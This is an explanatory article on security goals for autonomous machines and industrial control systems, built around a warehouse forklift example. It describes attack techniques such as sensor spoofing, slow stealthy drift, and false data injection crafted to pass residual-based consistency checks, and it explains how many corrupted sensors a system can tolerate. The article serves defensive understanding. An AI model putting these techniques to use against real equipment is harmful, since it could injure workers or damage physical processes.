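# Security goals for autonomous and robotic systems that act in the physical world

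## From protecting data to protecting people and equipment

Cyber-physical security is the part of computer security that deals with machines controlled by software, such as factory lines, trains, infusion pumps, warehouse vehicles and robots. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment "operational technology", to distinguish them from the information technology of offices and data centres. Computer security developed to protect stored information, and its classic goals describe what should not happen to data. An attack on a computer that steers a vehicle or doses a drug can also injure people and break equipment, and specialists disagree about what the goals of security should be for such systems.

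A driverless forklift in a warehouse where people also work might move at 2 m/s, a little faster than a brisk walk, and brake at 2 m/s², so it would need one second and one metre to stop. If an intruder breaks into its computer and copies its map of the building, the company loses a secret and may lose stock later, but nobody on the warehouse floor is affected. If the intruder instead sends a drive command while a worker is standing in front of the forks, the forklift can crush the worker's leg without the company losing any secrets.

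### The triad and where it came from

The classic security goals, which specialists call the triad, are confidentiality (no unauthorised reading), integrity (no unauthorised change) and availability (usable when needed). In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of use. They credited the scheme to earlier specialists such as Anderson. They were writing about shared computers, whose users should not all have the same powers. One of their examples is an online warehouse inventory system. The company would want to hide its reports from outsiders, and perhaps from most of its own staff, because the reports show how well the warehouse manager is doing. The computer in this example does not control any equipment. Denial of use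 included even firing a bullet into the computer, but the harm they considered was still loss of access to information.

The communications standard ISO 7498-2 (1989) formally defined the three goals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published the twin text, *Security Architecture for Open Systems Interconnection for CCITT Applications* (1991). In that text, confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, entities or processes. Data integrity means that data "has not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner", and availability means being "accessible and useable upon demand by an authorized entity". The definition of denial of service includes "the delaying of time-critical operations", so lateness already counted as a security failure. The standard covered only the path between communicating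 systems and left to others the measures needed inside "end systems", which include forklifts.

In practice, the three goals did not get equal attention. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, described preventing unauthorised disclosure as security's traditional main concern, with integrity and denial of service secondary. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues similarly observed in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that integrity and availability had always been in the definitions, but confidentiality had received most of the work.

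### The control loop and its points of entry

Computer-controlled machines run in a repeated cycle called the control loop. Sensors take measurements, a controller decides what to do, actuators carry out the decision, and the sensors measure the changed world. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2019) depicts this arrangement in general form as a physical system with sensors and actuators attached and a network connecting them to the controllers.

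A laser scanner on the forklift measures the distance to whatever is ahead. An internal network carries the measurement to the controller, a small computer that compares it with the planned route and calculates a speed. The network then carries that speed to the actuators (the drive motor, steering and brake). The forklift moves, the distance ahead changes, and the cycle repeats many times a second. A supervisor monitors the fleet on a screen and can stop or restart a forklift.

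An attacker can enter at every one of these points:

- At the sensor, the attacker can shine a laser into the scanner so that it registers clear floor where a person stands. This is spoofing, feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it takes for a real one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots with learned AI, list spoofed laser ranging among the attacks that can impair obstacle detection. The attacker has not logged in to anything.
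- On the network, the attacker can forge a message, change one, or hold one back.
- In the controller, the attacker can rewrite the program, or merely change a setting such as the distance at which braking begins.
- At the actuator, the attacker can command the motor directly and bypass the controller's decision.
- At the operator's screen, the attacker can show an empty aisle. The supervisor then restarts a truck that had stopped for a good reason, acting in good faith and with full authority.

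Cardenas describes stealthy attacks, in which the attacker adds errors to sensor data that are each too small for the fault detector to flag. Over a long period, these errors drive the system into a dangerous condition. If the forklift's estimate of its position drifted by one centimetre a minute, the forklift would be 60 cm off course after an hour, which could put it in the pedestrian lane.

### Safety and security

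Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which English separates. Engineers have argued for decades about the boundary between them. In the traditional division described by Feng and colleagues, safety deals with random faults, such as a worn brake, and unintended interactions, while security deals with an adversary's deliberate actions. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal to clarify the Chinese terminology, cites the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Because this definition doesn't specify a cause, it can also cover harm caused by an intruder. Even a "safe" machine carries some risk. According to *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), under British and Australian regulation a risk is tolerable once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate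 to the benefit.

"On the Meaning of Safety and Security" (Burns, McDermid and Dobson, 1992) distinguishes safety from security by the kind of harm, regardless of motive. As Gleirscher and Kugele quote it, a service is safety-critical if its behaviour could be enough to cause "absolute harm" to resources for which its operator is responsible, and security-critical if it could cause "relative harm" but never absolute harm. A crushed leg is plausibly absolute harm, since it is bad for the worker whoever else gains or loses. The copied map hurts the company mainly by helping a thief or a competitor, so that harm is relative. On these definitions, the forklift's drive control is safety-critical even when a hacker misuses it, and it cannot also be security-critical because of the words "but never", which is awkward for anyone who has to defend it against hackers.

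The scheme of Avižienis and colleagues avoids the difficulty by separating the causes of failure from the consequences. It defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and security as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It classifies the causes, called faults, separately, partly by whether they are malicious. A malicious fault can therefore lead to a safety failure, as in the attack with the drive command. Feng and colleagues make the same point about a spoofed laser scanner. The attack is a security incident because someone intended it and a safety incident because it can cause a collision, and an unlucky reflection could produce the same misreading.

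A machine can also do harm when all its parts work correctly. Gleirscher and Kugele give the example of a mobile robot that kills someone because its designers gave it no way to stop early for moving obstacles.

### Hazards, safe states and safety functions

Safety engineers define a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to injury or damage. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) quotes a stricter definition, a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. A forklift travelling at full speed with a blind scanner is in a hazardous state even if the aisle is empty. In the worst case, a worker steps out from behind a rack less than a metre ahead. The stricter definition is useful because designers can control the state of the forklift but have far less control over where people walk.

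A safe state is a condition, often standstill or power-off, in which engineers judge that the machine poses no unacceptable danger. A safety function is a device or program meant to keep the machine out of hazardous situations or bring it to a safe state. On the forklift, it might be a circuit that cuts the motor and applies the brake whenever the scanner detects something within 1.5 metres.

Rushby retells an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that shows how much such a function depends on its default. A program protecting a nuclear reactor checks a series of measurements against their limits, marks those beyond the limit as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations trip. The program is safer if it starts with every measurement marked as tripped and clears each one only after checking it, because an interruption then causes a needless shutdown but no danger.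 The more obvious design starts with everything untripped and looks for violations, but if it is interrupted halfway, it may never check a measurement that is beyond its limit.

A reactor or a forklift can be put into a safe state by shutting it down, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Engineers therefore distinguish fail-safe designs, which stop safely after a fault, from fail-operational designs, which keep working.

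### Why accident statistics do not carry over to attackers

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the probabilities often come from experience with similar equipment. Peter Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* shows how an intruder can change these probabilities. Suppose a protective device in a building's electrical installation malfunctions about once a year, and the safety analysis accepts this rate. An intruder who can reprogram the device through the building's smart meter can make it malfunction every day, even if staff reset or replace it each time and the quality of the hardware has not changed.

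Ladkin goes further and argues that engineers should not assign a probability to attack at all. The chances depend on who has discovered the flaw, who has written a program to exploit it and who wants to use it, and these can change overnight even if the machine does not. He would rate a flaw by the severity of the hazard it could trigger and by its position on a five-step scale, which runs from a flaw nobody knows about to an exploit already installed and ready to run.

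An attacker can choose which failures happen together as well as when they happen. Suppose that the forklift has a scanner and, as a backup, a bumper switch that cuts the power on contact, and that each is out of action for one hour in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both are out together for 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 of the time, or one hour in 100 million. Rushby notes that redundancy needs failures to be statistically independent, or very nearly so, and Cardenas notes that protections against accidents generally assume that failures are independent and non-malicious. An attacker who controls the computer that both devices report to can switch both off at the same time, and can wait until someone is in the aisle, so the figure of one hour in 100 million does not apply to such an attack.

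The same holds for duplicate communication routes. *A Probabilistic Characterization of Random and Malicious Communication Failures* (2017), a mathematical study of control over networks, treats synchronised message failures on all parallel paths as the worst case for data-corruption attacks.

Driscoll (2016), a Honeywell engineer, thinks the gap is narrower. In *The Intertwining of Safety and Security*, a message to a system safety mailing list, he argues that when a design has to meet extremely strict failure targets, it must withstand the worst of nature, which can produce nearly anything a human attacker could. A system correctly designed to those targets would therefore already handle the attacks that matter for safety, except for coordinated attacks on independent components. That exception is important for the forklift, because its backup is useful only if the scanner and the bumper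 fail separately. The argument also assumes aviation-grade targets, which few warehouse trucks are likely to meet.

### What changes when software moves things

Physical harm often cannot be undone. Rushby describes database systems in which a failed transaction leaves no trace because the system reverses every step. A warehouse can similarly restore its stock records from last night's backup, but it cannot undo an injury to a worker's leg. Feng and colleagues call physical actions "typically irreversible", and for that reason they list the ability to recover from a failure as a goal separate from the ability to withstand one. Detecting an intruder a week later also helps much less when the harm was complete in a second than when copied files are still spreading.

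Control also has deadlines, and in hard real-time systems a correct answer that arrives late can be catastrophic. The forklift needs one metre to stop once the brake engages, and it travels 20 cm in every tenth of a second before that. An attacker who delays the stop command by half a second doubles the stopping distance to two metres without reading or altering any data. Defenders have to meet the same deadlines, since their own measures can interrupt a process. Cardenas mentions a power plant that shut down because a computer rebooted after a software patch.

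Autonomous and robotic systems take input directly from the physical world. An office computer receives most of its data through accounts and connections that somebody administers, but an autonomous forklift's scanner accepts light from any source, including a laser aimed by someone with no authorized access and reflections from shiny pallet wrap. A measurement can therefore travel from a genuine sensor to the controller without any tampering and still be false. Engineers say that such a measurement lacks veracity. The controller acts on the error and moves the forklift, so the scanner takes its next measurement from a different position.

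### Four views of the goal

Specialists hold four different views on what security should aim for. Some think confidentiality, integrity and availability are still enough, as long as engineers apply them to commands, sensor readings and timing as well as to files. Others, drawing on control engineering, want operators to be able to steer the process and work out its true state even during an attack. A third group would start from the injury or damage to be prevented, such as a forklift striking a worker, and work backwards to the system states and commands that security must rule out. The fourth view concerns robots in which a learned AI model helps perceive, plan or act. Its supporters want firm limits on which people, messages and model outputs can cause physical action.

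## The view that confidentiality, integrity and availability are enough

A forklift can hurt people by moving when it should not or by failing to stop, and its controller starts and stops it based on sensor readings. An attacker who wants to make the forklift hit a worker by tampering with its computers can send a false command or reading, or block one that the machine needs. False commands and readings are failures of integrity, and missing ones are failures of availability. People who think the triad is still enough conclude that physical danger makes breaches more harmful but doesn't give security a new kind of thing to protect. They therefore move integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality in the order of priority.

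In *Secure Control* (2008), Alvaro Cardenas, Saurabh Amin and Shankar Sastry applied this idea to control systems by redefining each goal around the control loop. Integrity became the ability to maintain the system's operational goals by preventing, detecting or surviving deception, in which a component accepts false information as true. Availability became the same ability when an attacker blocks sensor data, commands or the actuators' response. Confidentiality meant keeping an eavesdropper from working out the machine's physical state.

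Besides deception and blocking, they considered direct attacks on the actuators or other equipment, such as cutting the forklift's brake line. They thought algorithms could at best detect such an attack, and left prevention to measures like guards and cameras. A defender of the triad can accept this exception, since preventing physical sabotage is outside the scope of any theory of computer security.

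The view is also attractive for practical reasons, because access control, message signing and backup equipment already exist and security staff know how to use them. It lets a company that runs both offices and warehouses assess all its systems in the same terms.

### How NIST ranks the goals

In the third revision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) widely used *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) write that security objectives for operational technology typically put integrity and availability first, followed by confidentiality, "but also must consider safety as an overarching priority". The 2022 draft of that revision had the same ranking but not the clause about safety.

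The incidents that Stouffer and colleagues list fit the triad fairly well. Blocked or delayed messages are a loss of availability. Unauthorised changes to commands or alarm limits, false information on operators' screens, and altered software are losses of integrity. Interference with a safety system is a loss of integrity if the attacker reprograms the system, or of availability if the attacker disables it.

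However, the guide has a second ranking, worded differently, in a table comparing the two kinds of system. Stouffer and colleagues put the confidentiality and integrity of data first for information technology, but human safety first for operational technology, "followed by protection of the process". Neither ranking settles whether integrity or availability should take priority when the two conflict.

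They also offer two ways to grade how serious a breach would be. One, from a US federal standard, rates a system as low, moderate or high impact for each of the three goals. The other, based on the industrial standard ISA 62443-3-2, rates the consequences directly. On their sample scale for the second method, a death on site is high impact, a major injury is moderate, and an outage at several sites that takes a day or more to repair can be high. A major injury can therefore rank below a long outage. Companies can change the scale to suit their business, but they have to decide how an injury compares with lost production, and the three goals provide no basis for that comparison.

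NIST opened work on a fourth revision in January 2026 with NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), and released a full draft on 21 September. According to the announcement, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the draft makes these changes:

- It covers more industries, including water, food and agriculture, freight rail and shipping, as well as industrial equipment connected to cloud services.
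- It follows the structure of version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for organising security work, and moves risk management under the framework's "Govern" function.
- It ties the management of operational risk more closely to the management of risk across the whole organisation.
- It gives more guidance on keeping track of equipment and monitoring networks.
- It adds advice on protecting the functions that administer a system and on "zero trust", the principle that a device or user should not gain trust merely by being inside the network.

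The list does not include the ranking of the goals. Comments closed on 30 November 2026, and Revision 3 remains the final version of the guide.

Some practitioners think the ranking is the wrong kind of list. Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity to OT* collected reactions to the draft of Revision 3, including a complaint from Vytautas Butrimas, an industrial security specialist, that the summary listed "the IT security priorities of confidentiality, integrity, and availability". He was wrong about the order, since the draft already put confidentiality last. But his larger objection, that a document about physical processes should not put the protection of data first, applies to any order. He wanted engineering to count as a third field beside information technology and operational technology, with its own hazard analysis and protective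 measures, and he hoped the senior plant engineer would have the final say on each recommendation.

Julia O'Toole, founder of the security company MyCena, was more positive in the same article, though she too wanted availability, safety and the environment to come first. The safety clause in the final text addresses part of Butrimas's complaint but leaves the three information goals in place. The US Department of Defense went further in its guide for control systems, which lists human safety and environmental safety as separate mission objectives alongside availability and integrity.

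### Why availability has a deadline

Office staff usually think of availability as the share of time a service is running. A service that runs 99.99% of the time is down for about 8.6 seconds a day. Few users of a stock database would notice that, but a forklift moving at 2 m/s covers 17 metres in the same time.

A network that never goes down and delivers every message can also endanger a machine if some messages arrive too late. According to Stouffer and colleagues, offices need to move a lot of data but can tolerate delay, while control systems can manage with modest amounts of data but cannot tolerate long delays or large variations in delay. Cardenas, Amin and Sastry explain that most computer services carry on normally after an interruption, but some physical processes are unstable without constant correction, so even a short loss of sensor data can lead to irreparable damage.

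For the forklift, the distance needed to stop is

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brake engages and a is the rate of braking. With v = 2 m/s and a = 2 m/s², this comes to 2t + 1 metres, which is why a stop command 0.5 seconds late costs the forklift an extra metre.

The same formula gives a deadline for starting to brake. Suppose the safety circuit reacts when the scanner detects a person 1.5 metres ahead. Braking takes one metre, which leaves half a metre, or 0.25 seconds at full speed, for the scanner, network, controller and brake to respond. If the total delay is 0.5 seconds, the forklift travels the first metre at full speed, brakes for only the last half metre and reaches the person at about 1.4 m/s.

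Availability for this forklift thus means that the stop command takes effect within 0.25 seconds of detection. A defender of the triad can adopt that definition without adding a fourth goal, and it is precise enough to test. But the 0.25-second limit came from the forklift's speed, its brakes and the range of its scanner. An engineer has to know what the forklift might hit to define "available" precisely. Control engineers also object that a process can count as available even when nobody can control it.

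### Industrial requirements without a ranking

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial automation security, takes a different approach from NIST's ranking. Part 3-3 (2013) groups technical requirements under seven headings called foundational requirements.

| Foundational requirement | What it could mean for the forklift |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | The forklift checks who or what is connecting to it. |
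| Use control | A supervisor can restart a truck but cannot change its braking distance. |
| System integrity | Nobody can alter the program or its messages unnoticed. |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the map of the building. |
| Restricted data flow | A computer in the office cannot send messages directly to the drive motor. |
| Timely response to events | Staff learn of an attempted break-in quickly and have records to investigate it. |
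| Resource availability | The controller keeps its essential functions going during a flood of messages. |

Three of the headings, system integrity, data confidentiality and resource availability, correspond to the triad. The rest mostly describe ways to achieve those goals. "Timely response to events" covers noticing and handling security incidents, so it does not impose the 0.25-second deadline.

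The standard lets a company choose a different security level for each of the seven requirements instead of putting them in a fixed order. It defines four levels by the threat a system should withstand, from casual or accidental misuse at level 1 to a highly motivated attacker with extensive resources and specialist skills at level 4. A company might choose level 3 for the integrity of the forklift's controller and level 1 for the confidentiality of its battery readings, and the reverse for a server that stores customers' orders. This is more useful than a single ranking because the reason for each choice can differ between machines.

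The standard also includes physical outcomes under the traditional security goals. Under system integrity, it requires a control system to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. On the forklift, this could mean cutting the motor and applying the brake. The requirement is sensible, but it concerns what the machine does after an attack has succeeded, which is very different from checking that nobody has altered a message.

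### Physical safety as a kind of integrity

*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) extends the triad furthest. It describes for developers what robots built on ROS 2, a widely used set of free software, need to protect and how attackers might reach it. The document, still marked as a draft at its last revision in January 2021, sorts a robot's assets into privacy, integrity and availability. Integrity includes the protection of stored data and actuator commands, and also physical safety: "The robotic system must not harm its users or environment." Availability includes answering commands in a reasonable time and delivering sensor data shortly after a sensor produces it.

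One of their examples shows why they include physical safety among the security goals. A robot follows its user and drives faster the further away the user appears to be. Its developer has installed another company's tracking program, which is malicious. The program falsely reports that the user is very far away, and the robot suddenly accelerates into them.

If the forklift followed a worker in this way, it might set its speed in metres per second to half its distance from the worker in metres. With the worker two metres ahead, it would drive at 1 m/s and need 25 cm to stop. If the tracker wrongly reported four metres, the forklift would drive at 2 m/s and need one metre to stop. The injury follows from this false reading, which is a failure of integrity, as defenders of the triad would expect.

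Moulard and colleagues also give a good example of designing for availability. A robot ordered to travel at a certain velocity may keep travelling if an attacker cuts its connection, so they recommend giving it a destination instead. A forklift on its way to bay 14 can then stop when it gets there, even if it receives no further messages.

### Whether "integrity" becomes too broad

This breadth makes it harder to tell what "integrity" requires. An engineer can check integrity in the ITU's sense, the absence of unauthorised changes to data, by comparing what one computer sent with what another received. Moulard and colleagues introduce integrity more broadly, as the requirement that attacks should not modify the robot's behaviour. But their entry for physical safety does not mention attacks. Gleirscher and Kugele's mobile robot, which kills someone because its designers gave it no way to stop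 early, would violate that entry even though no attack had modified its behaviour.

The paper's threat table has separate columns for physical safety, the integrity of the robot and the integrity of data, which its list of assets groups together. Writing to a robot's internal communication channel without permission gets the maximum risk score of 15. The table lists this attack as affecting physical safety and the integrity of the robot, but not the integrity of data. The separate columns are useful to a developer because the three can fail separately.

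A spoofed laser scanner causes a similar difficulty. Its data have kept their integrity under the ITU's definition, because nobody altered them, but have lost it under Cardenas, Amin and Sastry's, because the controller accepts false data as true. A promise to protect the integrity of the forklift's readings therefore covers spoofing only under the second definition.

Defenders can reply that the triad was meant only to classify the ways an attack can succeed, and that engineers then use other methods to find measures against them. Stouffer and colleagues suggest something close to this when they advise companies to consider adding cyberattacks to their existing safety hazard analyses. Security staff would look for false, altered and missing messages, and safety engineers would work out which of them could hurt someone.

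That division of labour is reasonable, but it makes the triad a checklist for finding attacks, and the security goals have to come from the hazard analysis. For example, the malicious tracker is an installed component and could have valid credentials, so its messages could carry a correct signature. Moulard and colleagues recommend that components check the content of the messages they receive as well as their source. To check content, the forklift needs a rule such as a maximum speed near people, and somebody has to derive that rule from the harm the forklift can do to a person.

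### When the goals conflict

A fixed order of priority can lead to the wrong response. Suppose that the forklift accepts only commands with a valid digital signature, and it receives a stop command whose signature is damaged. If integrity comes first, the forklift should reject the command and keep driving. But obeying a false stop in a warehouse usually delays work by a few minutes, while ignoring a real one may cause someone to lose a leg. The forklift should therefore obey the stop command, although it should reject a drive command with the same damage. Putting availability first, if that means acting on whatever arrives, would make it obey both.

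An attacker could exploit the more lenient rule by sending false stop commands all day, which would halt work in the warehouse. The company might accept that risk for a forklift, but the tradeoff would be much worse for a vehicle that is dangerous when it stops.

Software updates can force a choice between integrity and availability. An update can close a weakness that lets attackers alter the controller, but Stouffer and colleagues note that operators may have to plan the necessary outage days or weeks ahead. Until then, the company keeps the machine available by accepting a known threat to its integrity. Access control can also hinder the response to an emergency, and they advise that strict access control should not hamper the interaction between people and machines. For example, a supervisor should be able to stop a truck without entering a password.

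The word "typically" in NIST's ranking leaves room for such cases, and the safety clause gives a way to settle them. Stouffer and colleagues state the rule elsewhere: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Taken literally, this is too strict, because checking a signature takes time, and a check that lasts one millisecond lengthens the forklift's stopping distance by 2 mm. The sensible reading is that all the checks together must fit within the 0.25 seconds available. The rule works well on that reading, but it uses safety to choose between integrity and availability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the three goals are enough.

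### Longer lists

Other specialists have tried to repair the triad by adding to it. In *Fighting Computer Crime* (1998), the American security researcher Donn Parker proposed six properties. He kept the original three and added possession, authenticity and utility. Parker was writing about information, but his additions describe some of the forklift's problems better than the triad does:

- Possession, or control, is lost when an intruder obtains a working login to the forklift, even before the intruder uses it to read, change or block anything.
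- Authenticity means that information is genuine, for example that a drive command really comes from the dispatcher. It is a more exact name for what a forged command violates than integrity is.
- Utility means that information is fit for use. If the scanner reports six feet and the controller takes the number as metres, the reading is intact and on time, but the controller thinks that a person less than two metres away is six metres away.

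A spoofed scanner reading is still awkward to place, because it comes from the genuine scanner.

Hugh Boyes, a British engineer, added safety and resilience to Parker's six in *Cybersecurity and Cyber-Resilient Supply Chains* (2015). Safety here means preventing states that could lead to injury or to damage to the environment or assets, and resilience means being able to recover from adverse events in good time. Because the list includes safety separately, developers don't need to treat physical safety as part of integrity, and those who read the list are less likely to assume that signed messages are enough to protect people.

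But safety is a result that the other properties help to secure, and listing it beside them as an eighth item hides that relation. A forged command can breach authenticity, a delayed command can breach availability, and a misread unit can breach utility. Each of these breaches can injure a worker. The longer list also leaves open which property takes priority when two conflict, as when authenticity is a reason to ignore the damaged stop command and safety is a reason to obey it.

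## The view that security means keeping the process controllable and observable

Suppose an intruder has disabled the steering motor on the forklift. The forklift's computers run, its network delivers every message on time, and it still drives, but nobody can turn it. Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis on attacks against industrial plants, asks whether "an up-and-running but uncontrollable process" should count as available. A defender of the triad could answer no, since the steering isn't usable when needed, but Krotofil objects that "available" would then mean one thing for the network and another for the physical process.

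Krotofil, Kursawe and Gollmann (2019), in *Securing industrial control systems*, proposed controllability, observability and operability as the core objectives for control systems. They kept the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability for the computers and networks that support the process. In their view, protecting those computers better does not necessarily make the plant more secure, partly because an attacker can use the physics of the process to carry an attack. In a hardware experiment that Krotofil describes, changing the position of an inlet valve made vapour bubbles form in the liquid, which could stop the flow through a pump without the attacker sending the pump any command.

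### What the three properties mean

The first two terms come from control engineering, where Rudolf Kalman defined them for linear systems in the 1960s. Krotofil restates them informally and adds the third:

- A system is controllable if, for any two valid states, some input takes it from one to the other in a finite time.
- It is observable if its outputs over some period are enough to work out the state it started in.
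- It is operable if it can achieve acceptable operation, including under conditions other than those it was designed for.

What counts as acceptable depends on the situation, so Krotofil divides operability further. Resilience is the ability to absorb a disturbance caused by an attack. Survivability is the ability to keep working at a suboptimal level, with higher costs or lower output. Graceful degradation means keeping limited but safe functions and being able to shut down safely. A resilient forklift might operate normally when one speed sensor gives false readings. If it lost a second sensor, it might survive by slowing to 0.5 m/s, and if it lost its scanner, it might degrade gracefully by lowering its load and stopping.

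Observability matters because operators who cannot determine the state of a process are, as Krotofil puts it, "controlling a fiction". A process can remain observable when the screen shows false data, because operators may still find the truth in stored records, the controller's memory, a physical gauge or a related sensor. It can also remain controllable after an attacker breaks one valve, because the control system can often compensate with others. Making a process unobservable or uncontrollable is therefore harder than the popular phrases "loss of view" and "loss of control" suggest.

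### The Kemuri water company

Krotofil illustrates the properties with an intrusion at the Kemuri Water Company. Woodie (2016) reports in *Verizon Outlines Disturbing AS/400 Breach At Water District* that Kemuri is an invented name for a real water district, which had asked the telecommunications company Verizon to assess its security. Verizon found that intruders had manipulated the flow of chemicals into the public water supply. The district's alarms let staff notice and reverse the changes quickly, and no customers were harmed.

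In Krotofil's reading, the intruders could operate valves but lacked the observability and full controllability they needed. They could not measure the effects of their actions, and they could not prevent intervention by the staff, who could still observe and control the process.

The case fits this reading, but it also fits others. *Verizon Investigation* (Atienza, 2016) says that the intruders did not seem to have the knowledge or the intent to do major harm. If they did not want to poison anyone, their failure to do so is weak evidence about what an attacker needs. Silicon UK reported that Verizon thought a little more time and knowledge of the control system could have led to serious consequences. This judgment supports Krotofil's point about what an attacker needs, although it is about something that did not happen.

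### Kalman's tests

For a linear system, engineers can check controllability and observability by calculation. They describe the system with two equations:

x(next) = A x + B u

y = C x

Here x lists the n numbers that describe the state, u is the command, and y lists the sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how commands affect it, and C what the sensors measure.

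Take a forklift driving in a straight line, with its position in metres and its speed in metres per second as the two numbers in its state. The command u is an acceleration in m/s², and each step lasts one second. Then:

position(next) = position + speed + u/2

speed(next) = speed + u

Writing a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, this gives A = [1 1; 0 1] and B = [1/2; 1].

Kalman's controllability test places the columns B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in a matrix. The system is controllable if this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. For the forklift, AB = [3/2; 1], which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2 and the forklift is controllable. For example, it can start from rest, move one metre and stop by accelerating at 1 m/s² for a second and then braking at 1 m/s² for a second.

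The observability test stacks the rows C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, and again requires rank n. If the only sensor measures position, C = [1 0] and CA = [1 1]. The rank is 2, so two position readings and the known command are enough to work out the speed. If the only sensor measures speed, C and CA are both [0 1] and the rank is 1, so no number of speed readings can show where the forklift started. An attacker who disables the position sensor makes this forklift unobservable, even if every other sensor and computer works.

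These tests leave out much that matters for safety. Controllability concerns whether a system can reach a state, not the states it passes through on the way. Suppose the forklift is moving at 2 m/s towards a worker 60 cm away. According to the controllability test, two one-second commands can bring it to rest 50 cm ahead of its current position: brake at 2.5 m/s², then accelerate forward at 0.5 m/s². But the brakes can manage only 2 m/s², and even with stronger brakes the forklift would first travel 80 cm, hitting the worker, and then roll back.

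### Data can be genuine, unaltered and false

The equation y = Cx assumes that the sensor readings have veracity, which Krotofil defines as "the property that an assertion truthfully reflects the aspect it makes a statement about". A digital signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot show that the reading was true when signed.

Krotofil collects several ways to make a genuine sensor produce false readings. Two studies showed how an attacker could do this without breaking into a computer. Shoukry and colleagues placed a thin electromagnetic device near a car's wheel-speed sensors to cancel the true magnetic signal and substitute another, which could give the anti-lock brakes false wheel speeds. Tu and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to shift the readings of temperature sensors, and wrote that an attacker in the next room could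 cause an infant incubator to overheat or overcool.

The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, since the controller responds to a false reading in the same way whatever caused it. The cause matters only when engineers choose a defence. Duplicate sensors, for example, protect much better against independent faults than against an attacker.

Krotofil suggests that a company can protect itself by preventing physical access to the sensors, designing the hardware to filter out harmful signals, or checking whether the readings are consistent with one another and with a model of the process. Only the consistency check can reveal a false reading that has already reached the controller, but it has a mathematical weakness.

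### False readings that fit the model

Electricity grid operators have long used consistency checks to find faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker could pass these checks. The control centre models its meter readings z as

z = Hx + e

where x is the state of the grid, H is a matrix that depends on its layout and lines, and e is measurement error. From the readings it calculates the best-fitting state, x̂:

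x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The matrix W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The control centre then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimated state. If the residual is larger than a set threshold, the control centre concludes that some readings are bad.

An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by an amount c can add a = Hc to the readings. Putting z + Hc into the formula changes the estimate to x̂ + c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc is just c. The new residual is

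(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

Suppose three equally accurate sensors measure the forklift's speed as 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 m/s. The estimate is their average, 2.0, and the residuals are 0, 0.1 and −0.1. If an attacker subtracts 1 m/s from the first reading only, the average falls to about 1.67 and the first residual becomes −0.67, which is easy to spot. If the attacker subtracts 1 m/s from all three, the estimate falls to 1.0 and the residuals do not change. The controller would then calculate a stopping distance of 25 cm when the forklift needs a metre.

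This attacker had to corrupt every sensor, but in a large grid each part of the state affects relatively few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed to corrupt only 10 meters to put a chosen error into one state variable. The attacker would also have to know H, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is generally hard to get. They used a simplified linear model of power flow, so the result shows a weakness in the check but doesn't show how easily someone could attack a working grid.

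### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

If the attacker can corrupt only some of the sensors, the controller may be able to recover the true state from the rest. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the condition for recovery when up to q sensors may be corrupted: any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses this as a requirement that the system remain observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

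The number is 2q because the attacker can create a tie. Suppose two states would produce different readings on only 2q sensors. The attacker can make q of those sensors match the false state while the other q match the true one. Each state is then consistent with all the readings if a different set of q sensors is corrupt, so the controller cannot tell which state is true.

Three independent speed sensors can therefore tolerate one corrupted sensor. If two report 2 m/s and one reports 0, the controller can accept 2 m/s, provided that no more than one is corrupted. This meets the condition because removing any two sensors still leaves one that measures the speed. Four sensors cannot tolerate two corrupted ones, because two might report 2 m/s and two might report 0. The controller could not tell which pair is correct, although the forklift could still stop when the sensors disagree. Tolerating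 two corrupted sensors takes five. In general, recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted.

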